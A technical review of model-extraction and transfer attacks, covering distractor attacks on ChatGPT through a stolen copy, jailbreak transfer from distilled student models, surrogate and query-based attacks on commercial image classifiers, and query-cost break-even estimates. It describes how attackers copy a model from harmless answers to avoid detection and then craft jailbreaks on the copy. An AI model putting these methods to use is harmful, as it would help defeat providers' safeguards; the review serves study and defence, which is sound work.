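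4. Five people each correct the sentence's grammar, and three others reject any version that is still ungrammatical or that really does answer the question.

Both ChatGPT and the copy answered "Stark Industries".

AddSent lowered the average F1 of the 16 models Jia and Liang tested from 75.4% to 36.4%. People's F1 fell by only 3.4 points when they read paragraphs with one randomly chosen distractor. In 96.6% of the failures that Jia and Liang analysed, the model's answer came from the added sentence. They conclude that all 16 models matched words shared with the question and failed to detect small changes that altered the meaning.

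The fourth step leaves up to five approved versions of a distractor. AddSent tries each version on the model under attack and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant called AddOneSent picks a version at random and needs no access to the model.

Birch and colleagues changed the method by generating a larger variety of distractors, testing them on the copy, and sending ChatGPT only those that had worked best. Unlike the gradient attacks on images and translations, this did not require the copy's parameters, so they could have used any model that can answer questions.

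### From 26% to 37%

| | Original attack | Examples chosen on the copy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the copy | 28% | about 54% | 26.08 points |
| Success on ChatGPT | 26% | about 37% | 11.01 points |

On ChatGPT, a rise of 11.01 points from 26% is a relative gain of about 42%, or about 790 more successes across 7,205 examples. Birch and colleagues write the gain as "11%", which could also mean a relative increase, from 26% to about 29%, but their chart's scale runs to 70%, which fits percentage points better.

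With this many examples, chance has little effect. If both rates come from separate samples of 7,205, the margin of error of the difference is

1.96 · √(0.26 · 0.74 / 7,205 + 0.37 · 0.63 / 7,205) ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points either way. Even if the team had tested the original attack on only 1,000 examples, the margin would be about 3 points. Questions about the same paragraph are not fully independent, which widens it somewhat, but not to anywhere near 11.

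The attack was bound to succeed more often on the copy, because the team chose these examples for having fooled it. About 42% of that gain carried over to ChatGPT. Birch and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on ChatGPT to its training with human feedback and its size. They say it has 175 billion parameters, 100 times as many as their own models, but they give their largest model 123 million, which would make the ratio over 1,400.

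ChatGPT's size is also uncertain. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) suggest in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* that GPT-3.5-Turbo may be smaller than the model it was based on, which would explain why it did worse on some tasks. But size isn't needed to explain the loss, because examples chosen for their effect on one model usually work less well on another.

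### What counts as a success

Birch and colleagues do not define a successful attack precisely. ChatGPT's exact match on unaltered questions was 74%, so it already failed on 26% of them, which is also the original attack's success rate. If any answer that isn't an exact match counts as a success, the original attack had no effect on ChatGPT, and the 11 points are the whole effect of the improved attack.

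A success might instead be a wrong answer to a question that ChatGPT had previously got right. The original attack would then have worked on about 19% of all questions and the improved one on about 27%, a gain of 8 points.

Other evidence on GPT-3.5 supports this second reading. Without using a stolen copy, *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) added similar distractors to SQuAD paragraphs and gave them to text-davinci-003, the model OpenAI adapted to make GPT-3.5-Turbo. Exact match fell from 74.5% to 57.9% with one worked example in the prompt, and from 77.9% to 57.5% with three. The model therefore lost 22 to 26% of its correct answers, close to the 26% for ChatGPT.

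The figures for the copy fit less well. In the same tests, seven models fine-tuned on SQuAD lost between 42% and 68% of their correct answers, but the original attack succeeded on only 28% of examples against Birch and colleagues' copy. Their version of AddSent may have been unusually weak, which would make it easy to improve on. They don't mention the human editing, and skipping it could explain the weakness. Even the improved attack's 54% on the copy is within the range that ordinary distractors reached on the other seven models.

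### Two missing comparisons

The improved attack used a larger pool of distractors, and the team filtered it with a question-answering model that had learned from ChatGPT. Of these changes, only the learning from ChatGPT required extraction. The 11-point gain is over the original attack, so it combines the effects of all these changes.

To isolate the effect of extraction, the team could have chosen examples using the RoBERTa-Large model they had already trained on SQuAD alone, then sent those examples to ChatGPT. If 37% had still succeeded, ChatGPT's answers would have contributed nothing to the attack; at 30%, the answers would have contributed 7 of the 11 points. The additional 7,205 queries would have cost about $3.60 at the price the team paid for extraction. A later jailbreak study includes a similar control, comparing a model before and after training on another model's outputs.

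One clue to the result is in their chart, where the improved attack raised success on the SQuAD-trained model by 26.89 points, slightly more than on the copy. The caption implies that the team chose these examples on the copy. If so, the two models share nearly all the weaknesses that the attack exploits, and the team would probably have selected many of the same examples using the SQuAD-trained model.

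The other missing test would pick one distractor at random from the enlarged pool for each question. This would show how much of the gain came from having different distractors rather than from selecting among them. If random distractors had fooled ChatGPT 33% of the time, the new pool would account for 7 of the 11 points, and selecting distractors with any model, stolen or not, would account for the other 4.

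Jia and Liang's paper contains the nearest available substitute for both tests. They chose distractors on one model and tried them on another, using models that had learned separately from SQuAD's human answers. The table gives F1 scores for two of these models, Match-LSTM and BiDAF, so a lower number means a more effective attack:

| Model attacked | No distractor | Random distractor | Chosen on the other model | Chosen on the model itself |
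|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM | 71.4 | 39.0 | 32.7 | 27.3 |
| BiDAF | 75.5 | 45.7 | 40.3 | 34.3 |

Random distractors caused most of the drop in score. Using the other model to choose them lowered the score by a further 5 to 6 points, about half as much as using the target itself. Neither model was a copy of the other, so a large part of the gain on ChatGPT could have come from choosing distractors with any competent question-answering model.

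These were small models from 2017, though, trained on the same data. ChatGPT probably resembles a SQuAD-trained model less than Match-LSTM resembles BiDAF, so extraction could help more.

Extraction might also help more with an attack like Jia and Liang's AddAny, which adds ten words of gibberish optimised against one model. AddAny reduced Match-LSTM's F1 to 7.6 when they optimised the words on Match-LSTM, but only to 58.4 when they optimised them on BiDAF, so it transferred worse than a random AddSent distractor. Such an attack depends on one model's peculiarities, which a faithful copy might reproduce but an ordinary surrogate would not. Birch and colleagues tested only the kind of attack that exploits a weakness many models share.

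Model Leeching also did not compare searching for distractors on the copy with searching on ChatGPT directly. Its 100,000 extraction queries would have been enough to try almost 14 distractors on ChatGPT for each of the 7,205 questions, whereas AddSent normally tries no more than five.

### Claims beyond the experiment

The experiment measured mistakes in reading comprehension. It did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse, because ChatGPT had no reason to refuse questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. A realistic version of the attack might plant a misleading sentence in a document that someone will ask a language model about. Lancaster University also warns in its press release, *AI researchers expose critical vulnerabilities within major LLMs* (2023), that attackers could bypass guardrails and expose confidential information, but the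 team tested neither.

One of the five authors, Peter Garraghan, was affiliated with both the university and Mindgard, an AI security start-up where he was chief executive. Such a company benefits commercially from evidence that AI systems are vulnerable, which is a reason to examine the comparison carefully but not evidence that the measurements are wrong.

The paper reports the 11% as an increase over the original AddSent attack, but Mindgard's *Model Leeching*, a web summary updated in December 2025, describes it as an increase over "directly optimizing against the production model". The two descriptions would agree if the team had used AddSent's usual selection step on ChatGPT, but the paper doesn't mention that they did.

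Mindgard's version is a much stronger claim, because it would mean that testing distractors on the copy produced a better attack on ChatGPT than testing them on ChatGPT itself. With the same pool of distractors, that is hardly possible, since an attacker who tries every distractor on the target finds all those that work. In Jia and Liang's tests, choosing distractors on the target always gave the best results. The copy could do better if it were given a larger pool, but the improvement would then come from the pool.

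### Retired target, few later tests

Nobody can now repeat the experiment exactly. Birch and colleagues do not say which version of GPT-3.5-Turbo they used, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists two main versions that predate the paper's appearance in September 2023. OpenAI shut both down on 13 September 2024 and scheduled the last remaining version for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

The team proposed repeating the attack on Google's Bard, Meta's LLaMA and other GPT models, but there appears to be no published repeat on a later model. The survey *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) describes the method's four stages and, based on the original work, calls the method a significant security concern.

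Researchers have tested later models with distractors, but without a stolen copy. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4 answered 250 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. Adding two misleading paragraphs lowered its F1 by 7.2 points, and adding four lowered it by 14.1. Meta tested Llama 3 on Jia and Liang's questions, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that it scored substantially lower on adversarial question answering than on ordinary question answering. Models newer than GPT-3.5 therefore still had the weakness that AddSent exploits, but these 2024 results don't show how often distractors mislead the models of 2026.

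## Jailbreaks found on distilled language models

The Model Leeching experiment did not compare its copy with a model that had never learned from ChatGPT, so it could not isolate the effect of extraction. Angell, Brinkmann and He made that comparison for jailbreaks in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025). They trained one open model on another's answers to harmless instructions, and jailbreaks then transferred better from the trained model to the one that had supplied the answers. A revised version appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026).

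### Scoring 10,329 prompts

Before training any copies, Angell and colleagues studied how jailbreaks transfer between existing models. They used a public benchmark of 10,329 prompts, which combines 313 harmful requests with 33 known ways of disguising a request. They sent each prompt ten times to each of 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and collected about two million responses. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters.

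OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored each response from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a fully helpful answer to the harmful request. A graded score matters because a model can stop refusing without giving real help. In a talk on the work, Angell (2026) showed a request so garbled that the model misunderstood it and replied with harmless general information. A judge that checks only for refusals would have counted this as a successful jailbreak.

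Most prompts got the same score on all ten attempts, but nearly one in five scored 0 on one attempt and 1 on another. Angell and colleagues call the average of the ten scores the jailbreak's strength and the highest its success. They use strength for the model on which the attacker prepares and success for the target. Using the highest score for the target suits an attacker who can keep trying, but it makes jailbreaks look more effective than they would be in a single attempt. A prompt that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten tries.

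### Similarity as shared neighbours

Angell and colleagues measured how similar two models are by comparing which harmless instructions each model represents similarly. A language model converts its input into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, which change from layer to layer. The researchers recorded the representations of 10,000 such instructions about 80% of the way through each model. They then found each instruction's 100 nearest neighbours, the other instructions with the closest representations.

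Let G₁ be the set of all pairs (instruction, neighbour) in one model and G₂ the set in the other. The similarity of the two models is the number of pairs in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

|G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

Here is an invented example with four instructions and only one neighbour each:

| Instruction | Nearest neighbour in model 1 | Nearest neighbour in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
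| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Poem about rain | Weather report | Cake recipe |
| Weather report | Poem about rain | Poem about rain |

The models share three of the five different pairs, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. With 10,000 instructions and 100 neighbours each, two unrelated models would share about one neighbour in 100 by chance, for a similarity of about 0.005.

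The measure depends only on which instructions are close together, so it works for models of different sizes and doesn't change when the representations are rotated. Gupta and colleagues' two networks, which have identical outputs but rotated representations, would have a similarity of 1.

### What predicted transfer among the 20 models

Angell and colleagues tested how well a jailbreak's strength on a source model predicted its success on a target model, using all 380 ordered pairs of 20 models. They counted a jailbreak as successful if its best score on the target was at least 0.5. They measured predictive accuracy with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

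A jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted its transfer well for every pair of highly similar models. For less similar pairs, the results varied, though strength was still a good predictor for some. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

A high AUROC does not mean that many prompts transferred. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts worked on the target, and they were the ten strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 1 even though almost all the prompts failed. Angell and colleagues also averaged the two directions of transfer, so the 380 pairs give only 190 distinct values, and a good average could hide poor transfer in the direction an attacker needs. Only six of the models have 14 billion parameters or more, so the tighter relation is based on only 15 pairs.

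Similarity may also be a proxy for the real cause of transfer. Models in the same family often share training data, and they were more similar to each other than to models from other families. Angell raised the possibility of a proxy in his talk and described the correlation as loose. A listener pointed out that refusal training would leave a model's representations of harmless prompts almost identical but completely change its response to harmful ones. Angell accepted that such counterexamples are possible. The team also chose the layer at 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is.

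*One Leak Away* (2025), which studies models that companies have fine-tuned from a public model, also provides evidence that representations help predict transfer. A predictor that used only the public model's representations judged whether jailbreaks would transfer to a new fine-tuned version with about 75% accuracy or better. How good that accuracy is depends on how often jailbreaks transferred overall, because always guessing the more common outcome could also score well above 50%.

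### Training on harmless answers

Angell and colleagues next changed how similar two models were and measured transfer again. They used three pairs, each with a target from one family and a smaller "student" from another. The student, which stands in for the extracted surrogate, was trained on the target's answers to about 52,000 harmless instructions. The attacker sent the target no harmful requests during this stage, so a provider watching for them would have had no reason to suspect the account.

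The training set also contained about 5,000 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmless text alone tends to weaken a model's safeguards, and Angell said in the talk that without these refusals the student no longer refused any requests. A student that answers every request directly would be useless for finding jailbreaks.

Similarity rose in all three pairs. The largest increase was from 0.28 to 0.42, for a Qwen student with 14 billion parameters and a Gemma target with 27 billion. These two models shared about 44 of every 100 neighbours before training and about 59 after. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. These changes are substantial, because similarities among the 20 original models rarely exceeded 0.5.

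Most of the increase came early in training, which suggests that fewer queries might have been enough. In the talk, Angell described about 5,000 harmless answers and 500 refusals, a tenth of the numbers in the 2025 paper. If the smaller figures apply to the published results, copying the model took far fewer queries than the paper implies.

### How much transfer improved

The team tested transfer first with the 10,329 fixed prompts and then with new attacks optimised on the student with white-box access. In each test, they averaged the success scores on the target of the jailbreaks that were strong on the student. Transfer rose for all three pairs in both tests, whatever minimum strength on the student they required.

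Angell and colleagues present these results as charts, without a table of values. The numbers along the charts' axes show roughly how high the scores were:

| Target | Student | Axis for fixed prompts | Axis for optimised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 0.90 to 1.00 | up to about 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 0.55 to 0.75 | up to about 0.24 |
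| Gemma-2, 27 billion | Qwen-2.5, 14 billion | 0.50 to 0.82 | up to about 0.1 |

These ranges limit the possible uplift. For the Qwen target, strong fixed prompts already scored about 0.9 before the student learned from it, so training could add at most about 0.1. In the talk, Angell called the gain on fixed prompts "a little bit marginal", though larger for the biggest pair.

He described the gain for optimised attacks as marginal for the smallest pair, almost 50% for the middle one and more for the largest. These are relative gains on low scores. If the middle figure refers to the 2025 chart, where scores reach only about 0.24, a 50% rise adds at most about 0.08. Even with the trained student, the score against Gemma stayed around 0.1 or below. The score averages partial successes and takes the best of ten attempts, so 0.1 doesn't mean that 10% of attacks worked.

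The optimised attacks were strings of mostly meaningless text. A faithful copy should help such attacks, like Jia and Liang's AddAny, more than it helps general-purpose tricks. The relative gains fit this, but the low scores suggest that the students reproduced only a small part of what these attacks depend on.

### The student before training as a control

The student before distillation is a public surrogate. It has the same architecture, original training data and developer as the distilled student, and the team tested both against the same target with the same judge. The difference in their scores therefore measures the uplift from distillation, without the differences in architecture and data that complicate the comparisons for images and BERT classifiers.

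The experiment doesn't show whether the student's jailbreaks transferred better because it was trained on the target's answers or just because it had extra training. To separate the two effects, the team could have trained a second student on the same instructions with answers from an unrelated model. If that student's jailbreaks had transferred to the target equally well, the gain would not have come from copying the target. The team could also have used the student trained on Llama's answers to attack Gemma, but they don't report such a test.

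In the test with fixed prompts, the uplift came entirely from a change in which prompts the team counted. The team counted only prompts that were strong on the student, and training changed which ones those were. The prompts and the target stayed the same, so each prompt worked on the target exactly as well as before. Suppose 100 prompts are strong on the untrained student, and 60 of them succeed fully on the target. The transfer score is 0.60. If training makes the student resist 20 of the 40 that fail on the target, the score rises to 60/80, or 0.75.

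The student became a better filter for choosing which prompts to send to the teacher (the target). Angell and colleagues write that the student's jailbreaks "become more effective on the teacher", but that can't be true of the prompts themselves, which were fixed. A better filter still helps an attacker, who can send the target fewer prompts that fail and so reduce the risk of losing the account.

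In one example from the talk, a student became a better filter. A role-play jailbreak had an average strength of almost 0.9 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, while Llama-3.1 mostly resisted it. After the Qwen model learned from Llama's harmless answers, it became much more resistant. Angell warned against drawing broad conclusions, since this was one jailbreak on which the two models had differed unusually widely. But it suggests that a student can learn some of a target's resistance, as well as its weaknesses, from harmless answers.

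The optimised attacks are a better test of whether copying produces new jailbreaks, because the team made them separately on each version of the student. The averages still cover only attacks that were strong on the student. The charts don't show how many attacks reached that strength, which also affects an attacker's overall success. The team used the "best checkpoint" from each training run without defining "best". If they chose the checkpoint whose attacks transferred most, some of the uplift could be luck.

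The 2025 paper concludes that the induced similarity "causally improves" transfer. The control supports the claim that the training improved transfer, but the training changed much more than similarity. Transfer scores also did not rise in step with similarity during training, which the team attributes to measuring similarity at only one layer. The abstract of the 2026 version uses the more cautious "systematically increases". Whether similarity is the cause hardly matters to an attacker, who would train on the target's answers in either case.

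### Open models without outside filters

The targets in the training experiment had at most 27 billion parameters, and no separate system checked their inputs or outputs. A commercial service may use a much larger model and have such checks, so the measured gains may not carry over to it. However, a 2024 study reports large relative gains in jailbreak success on commercial models after training a local model on harmless data.

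Angell and colleagues trained each of the three students once, with one set of training choices, and tried one kind of optimised attack. With so few student-target pairs, it's hard to know why the gains were larger for the bigger models. Larger students were paired with larger targets, and the model families also differed. Angell thought the student's size probably mattered more.

Training hardly changed the similarity between models from the same family. For example, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters became barely more similar to one with 8 billion. The team suggests that the smaller model's capacity limits how similar it can become, and notes that models in a family often already share training data or have learned from one another. An attacker who can download a model from the target's family may therefore gain little from extraction, though the paper gives no transfer scores for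 this case.

The experiment used models that were no longer current by 2026. Angell said in February of that year that attacks using optimised nonsense text no longer work well on most models.

### Jailbreaks that fail to transfer

Other researchers have found transfer much less reliable than these results might suggest. Angell and colleagues cite two papers from 2024 for this, especially for models with heavy safety training. One is *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, by Meade, Patel and Reddy. A trigger is a string of text that an attacker adds to many different requests. The other is *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks between Vision-Language Models*, by Schaeffer and colleagues.

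In a later paper, *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) explain the triggers by arguing that optimised text overfits the model on which the attacker made it. They added such a string to a harmful request, removed parts of the input one at a time, and measured how much each removal changed the model's reading of the request's intent. The string accounted for 63% of the total influence on the Llama 2 model used to optimise it, but 35% on a larger Llama 2 model, where the words that revealed the harmful intent had about twice as much influence as on the original. Swapping the two halves of the string reduced its share from 63% to 40% even on the original model.

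These percentages come from a single request, so they illustrate the explanation more than they prove it. However, the two models belong to the same family, which Angell and colleagues would expect to help transfer. They found that highly similar models always had good transfer, but the jailbreaks they studied were ready-made and mostly readable, so the finding may not hold for text that an attacker has optimised on one model.

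The 2026 version of Angell and colleagues' paper also reports that jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character transferred far more often than jailbreaks that put the request into a cipher. Angell and colleagues suggest that ordinary language exploits representations that many models share, while ciphers exploit the quirks of one model. The gap may also arise partly because a cipher only works on a model that can decode it.

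Factors other than the general similarity of two models may also predict transfer. In *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) studied suffixes, which are strings added to the end of a request, and each model's "refusal direction", the direction in its internal representations associated with refusing. The likelihood of transfer depended on how strongly the request alone activated this direction, how far the suffix pushed the model away from it, and how much the suffix shifted the representation in other directions. Similarity of meaning between requests was only weakly related to transfer. A copy might therefore need to match the target in how it refuses, which similarity on harmless prompts doesn't measure.

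Image jailbreaks seem to fail to transfer for a different reason. Gupta and colleagues jailbroke language models by directly altering their internal representations, and these attacks did not transfer to other models. The 2026 version of their paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, argues that image jailbreaks behave similarly. A model that accepts both images and text uses a component called a projector to convert images into its internal format, and each model's projector does this differently. The same small change to the pixels can therefore affect two models in unrelated ways, whereas words reach both in a more standard form.

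Gupta and colleagues also found that attacks on internal representations can transfer between such models if the representations are similar enough after the projector, so the 2024 failures don't rule out transfer. An extraction attacker would need the copy's projector to match the target's. It's unclear whether training the copy on text answers would achieve that, because Angell and colleagues tested only text models.

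### The case for safeguards outside the model

Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on refusal training alone. They reason that jailbreaks exploit the way models represent text in general, and that an attacker can copy enough of those representations from harmless answers. A company cannot withhold those answers because providing them is the purpose of its service. So they recommend separate classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs. Developers can audit and update these classifiers without retraining the model, and a classifier can judge a finished answer instead of having to predict it from the prompt.

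The recommendation is sensible, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. Angell and colleagues also say that stronger refusal training cannot fix the weakness. They did not test this by comparing weaker and stronger versions of the same target, and their role-play example shows that safety training made a large difference between Llama and Qwen. They also did not test an outside classifier. Attackers can copy classifiers too, as the work on BERT and on Proofpoint's filter shows, although they would then need one prompt that gets past both the classifier and the model.

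A safeguard outside the model can use transfer to detect jailbreaks. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) made 30,000 jailbreak prompts on three large open models and sent them to six small ones with at most about a billion parameters each. The rate of transfer varied, but the small models gave unsafe answers to the jailbreaks often enough to distinguish those prompts from harmless ones.

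Cai and colleagues have small models draft several answers to a prompt before the large model sees it, then give a classifier both the prompt and the drafts. Compared with giving the same classifier only the prompt, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks by 32.4% on average across two attack methods, while accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%. The reduction varied widely, with a standard deviation about as large as the average. Because the method relies on jailbreaks transferring to the small models, it offers the least protection against those that work only on the large one.

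## What an attacker can do without stealing the model

An attacker can prepare attacks on a public surrogate, as Angell and colleagues did with the student model before distillation, or search for attacks directly on the target without copying it. Copying the model is worth the queries only if it works better than both of these methods.

### Public models against Clarifai

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used surrogate models to attack Clarifai's commercial image classifier. They didn't know its design or training data, and they trained no model on its outputs. The surrogates were five public networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They took 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly and chose an unrelated wrong label for each.

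Attacks made on one network almost never produced the chosen label on another, with a success rate of at most 4% for any pair. The team therefore attacked several networks at once. If J_i is the probability that network i gives to the chosen label, the attacker changes the image to lower

−log(Σ α_i·J_i)

with equal weights α_i. A change that fools several networks is more likely to fool one more. When the team attacked four networks together and tested the fifth, the chosen label appeared for 11% to 46% of images.

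They then sent the targeted examples to Clarifai:

| Clarifai's answer | Made on one network (VGG-16) | Made on four networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the true label | 57% | 76% |
| Close to the chosen label | 2% | 18% |

Clarifai had its own set of labels, so the team judged by eye what counted as close. When the chosen label was "stupa", a Buddhist monument, Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". The changes were large, with a root-mean-square of about 31 steps on the 255-step brightness scale for the four-network examples and 24 for the others. The extra size probably doesn't explain the gap between 2% and 18%, because larger changes did not help attacks made on a single network.

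Stealing a copy of Clarifai's model would be worthwhile only if attacks made with the copy exceeded these rates. Zhao and colleagues later copied two Clarifai models but measured only fidelity, so their work doesn't show how much a copy improves attacks.

Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of their five networks were almost perpendicular, which does not necessarily contradict the explanation that attacks transfer because gradients align. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 values, so a random direction has an average absolute cosine of only about 0.002 with any gradient. A cosine of 0.02 would look like zero in a table but would be ten times that average. The attacks also changed the images a lot over 100 steps, so the position of the class boundaries mattered more than the gradient at the original image. In the example the team plotted, the boundaries of the five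 networks lined up closely.

### Which surrogates worked on four cloud services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. They attacked the image services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu with 180 combinations of surrogate and attack method, using 200 photographs for each. They trained the surrogates on public images in only ten categories, without using any answers from the services.

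The table gives results for recognising objects. The top two rows are averages over all surrogates of the ResNet family and nine attack methods:

| | Google | AWS | Alibaba | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label missing from the answer | 23.2% | 7.1% | 6.4% | 19.3% |
| Surrogate's wrong label in the answer | 10.0% | 3.8% | 9.7% | 2.9% |
| True label missing, random noise that fooled the surrogate | 39.1% | 16.5% | 25.4% | 36.7% |

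These rates include any mistakes the services would have made on unaltered photographs. They also depend on the team's handmade list of which service labels match each category.

The choice of surrogate mattered little. Differences between the services accounted for 64.5% of the variation in the top row, and the attack method accounted for another 24.3 percentage points. The surrogate's pretraining, extra training data, depth and the interactions between them added 1.4 points, though they added 9 to 11 points in a second task, telling men from women in photographs.

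A few properties did have an effect:

- Pretraining on the whole of ImageNet made the surrogates about 5 points more accurate. On objects, it lowered the untargeted success rate by about 2 points and raised the targeted rate by about 2.
- The 16-layer version of the VGG network beat the 11-, 13- and 19-layer versions by about 8 points, so neither the simplest nor the deepest surrogate was best.
- No family of architectures was best overall.

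Mao and colleagues conclude that it is very hard to define "similarity" between a surrogate and a target in a way that predicts transfer. Their results also contradict the rule that simpler surrogates are better. But they used only public surrogates, so the small differences between them don't show how much training a surrogate on a service's answers would have helped.

The bottom row of the table shows an attack that used no gradients. The team randomly raised or lowered every pixel by a tenth of the brightness range, redrawing the noise up to 1,000 times until the surrogate misclassified the photograph. This did better than the average gradient attack on every service. So at that noise size, many untargeted successes require no gradients from either a stolen or a public model. The noise is not a pure baseline, though, because the team used the surrogate to select it, which may also have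 favoured photographs that were easy to misclassify.

Public surrogates have improved since then. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used only CLIP, a public model that represents images and text in a shared space. The attacker lists the target's class names and searches for a pattern that moves images away from their own labels and towards one the attacker has chosen. The same pattern works on many different images.

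Reported success rates for targeted attacks that don't query the target system are as high as 85% on ImageNet classifiers, 84% on image search services and 80% on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The attacker needs to know the class names, but learning them takes far less effort than collecting thousands of answers.

### Estimating a gradient from the target's answers

Estimating the target's gradient one colour value at a time takes too many queries for large pictures. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so testing each one in both directions takes 536,406 queries for a single gradient.

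In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested random patterns instead of single pixels. The attacker adds a faint noise pattern u to the image x, then subtracts the same pattern, and compares the probability P of the chosen wrong label in the two answers. If adding the pattern gave the higher probability, the image should move towards u, and otherwise away from it. Repeating this with m patterns gives the estimate

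g ≈ (1 / 2mσ) · Σ [P(x + σu_i) − P(x − σu_i)] · u_i

where σ sets the strength of the noise. The attacker moves the image a small step along the sign of g, keeps every pixel within the permitted range, and starts again.

Each estimate used 50 queries, or 25 patterns. Because the gradient has 268,203 dimensions, an estimate from so few patterns typically has a cosine of only about 0.01 with the true gradient. The attack still works because the errors are random and tend to cancel out over hundreds of steps. A surrogate's gradient may have a higher cosine, but its errors don't cancel in the same way because the surrogate can be wrong about the same features at every step.

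The team also adapted the attack to services that return less information. If the service returns a score only for its top label, the attacker starts from a picture of the chosen class and gradually blends in the original photograph while keeping the chosen label on top. If it returns no scores, the attacker adds random noise to the current image many times, counts how often the chosen label stays on top, and uses that count as a substitute score.

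Ilyas and colleagues tested all three versions on Inception-v3, a public ImageNet network that they treated as a black box. Every attack was targeted, with a limit of ε = 0.05:

| The target returns | Success rate | Median queries per image | Cost per image at $2.40 per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
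| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

The price is one Clarifai charged at the time for a different classifier. The 90% rate is based on 100 images and the other rates on 1,000.

Ilyas and colleagues contrast their 94% success rate with the 18% that Liu and colleagues achieved on Clarifai. The contrast fairly describes the two methods, because direct queries let the attacker keep going until the attack works. But the 94% was measured on a local network, and the 18% on a commercial service with unfamiliar labels. Ilyas and colleagues show one success on a live service, in which Google Cloud Vision labelled a photograph of skiers as a dog at ε = 0.1.

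### When extraction needs fewer queries

Suppose extraction takes Q queries once, and a direct attack takes q queries per image. If both always succeed, extraction takes fewer queries in total when the attacker has more than about Q/q images. Shi and colleagues used 150,000 queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier, and Square Attack needed an average of 368 queries per image in Lukyanov and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. These figures put the break-even point at about 408 images, although the two papers attacked different targets.

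The success rates usually differ, so it is better to compare queries per success. Let s_E be the success rate with the extracted surrogate and s_D the rate of the direct attack. An attacker with n images spends Q + n queries on the extraction route, because each finished example still has to go to the target once. The two routes cost the same per success when

(Q + n) / (n·s_E) = q / s_D

which gives

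n = Q·s_D / (q·s_E − s_D)

When q is large, the number of images needed to break even is close to (Q/q)·(s_D/s_E). If attacks made with the copy work a fifth as often as direct attacks, the attacker needs about five times as many images to break even as they would if both worked equally often.

As an illustration, take the figures from Ilyas and colleagues for the direct attack, and assume that a copy costs a million queries and gives targeted attacks that succeed 20% of the time:

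| The target returns | Break-even with equal success | Break-even at the stated success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 87 images | 430 images |
| The top label and its probability | 21 images | 95 images |
| The top label only | 1 image | 2 images |

In 2018, extracting a model from a service that returned only labels could save an attacker queries after just 2 images. Direct attacks have since come to need far fewer queries. Xu and colleagues put the usual number for a targeted attack using only labels at 5,000 to 50,000. At 10,000 queries and 90% success, extraction saves queries only after about 450 images.

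The number of queries needed for extraction is even less certain. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) compares extraction attacks with budgets from under 2,500 queries to under 40,000. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) finds that attackers without any natural data usually need millions, averaging more than 100 queries for each example in the target's training set. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, that would be over 5 million. If a direct attack takes 368 queries per image, extraction could start to save queries at anywhere from 7 images to more than 13,000. Both papers concern how well the copy reproduces the target, and a copy that does this well after few queries may still give weak attacks, as Juuti and colleagues found.

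The medians in Ilyas and colleagues' results also understate how many queries direct attacks need. When the target returned all probabilities, eight of the 1,000 attacks failed within the limit of a million queries. Those eight alone would add about 8,000 queries per image to the average.

### What the query count leaves out

A direct attack sends thousands of nearly identical pictures, and a provider can detect this by comparing new queries with stored ones. Extraction with ordinary photographs is harder to detect, and an attacker who uses a public surrogate sends the provider nothing until the adversarial example is finished. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed may therefore prefer extraction to a direct attack even well below the break-even point.

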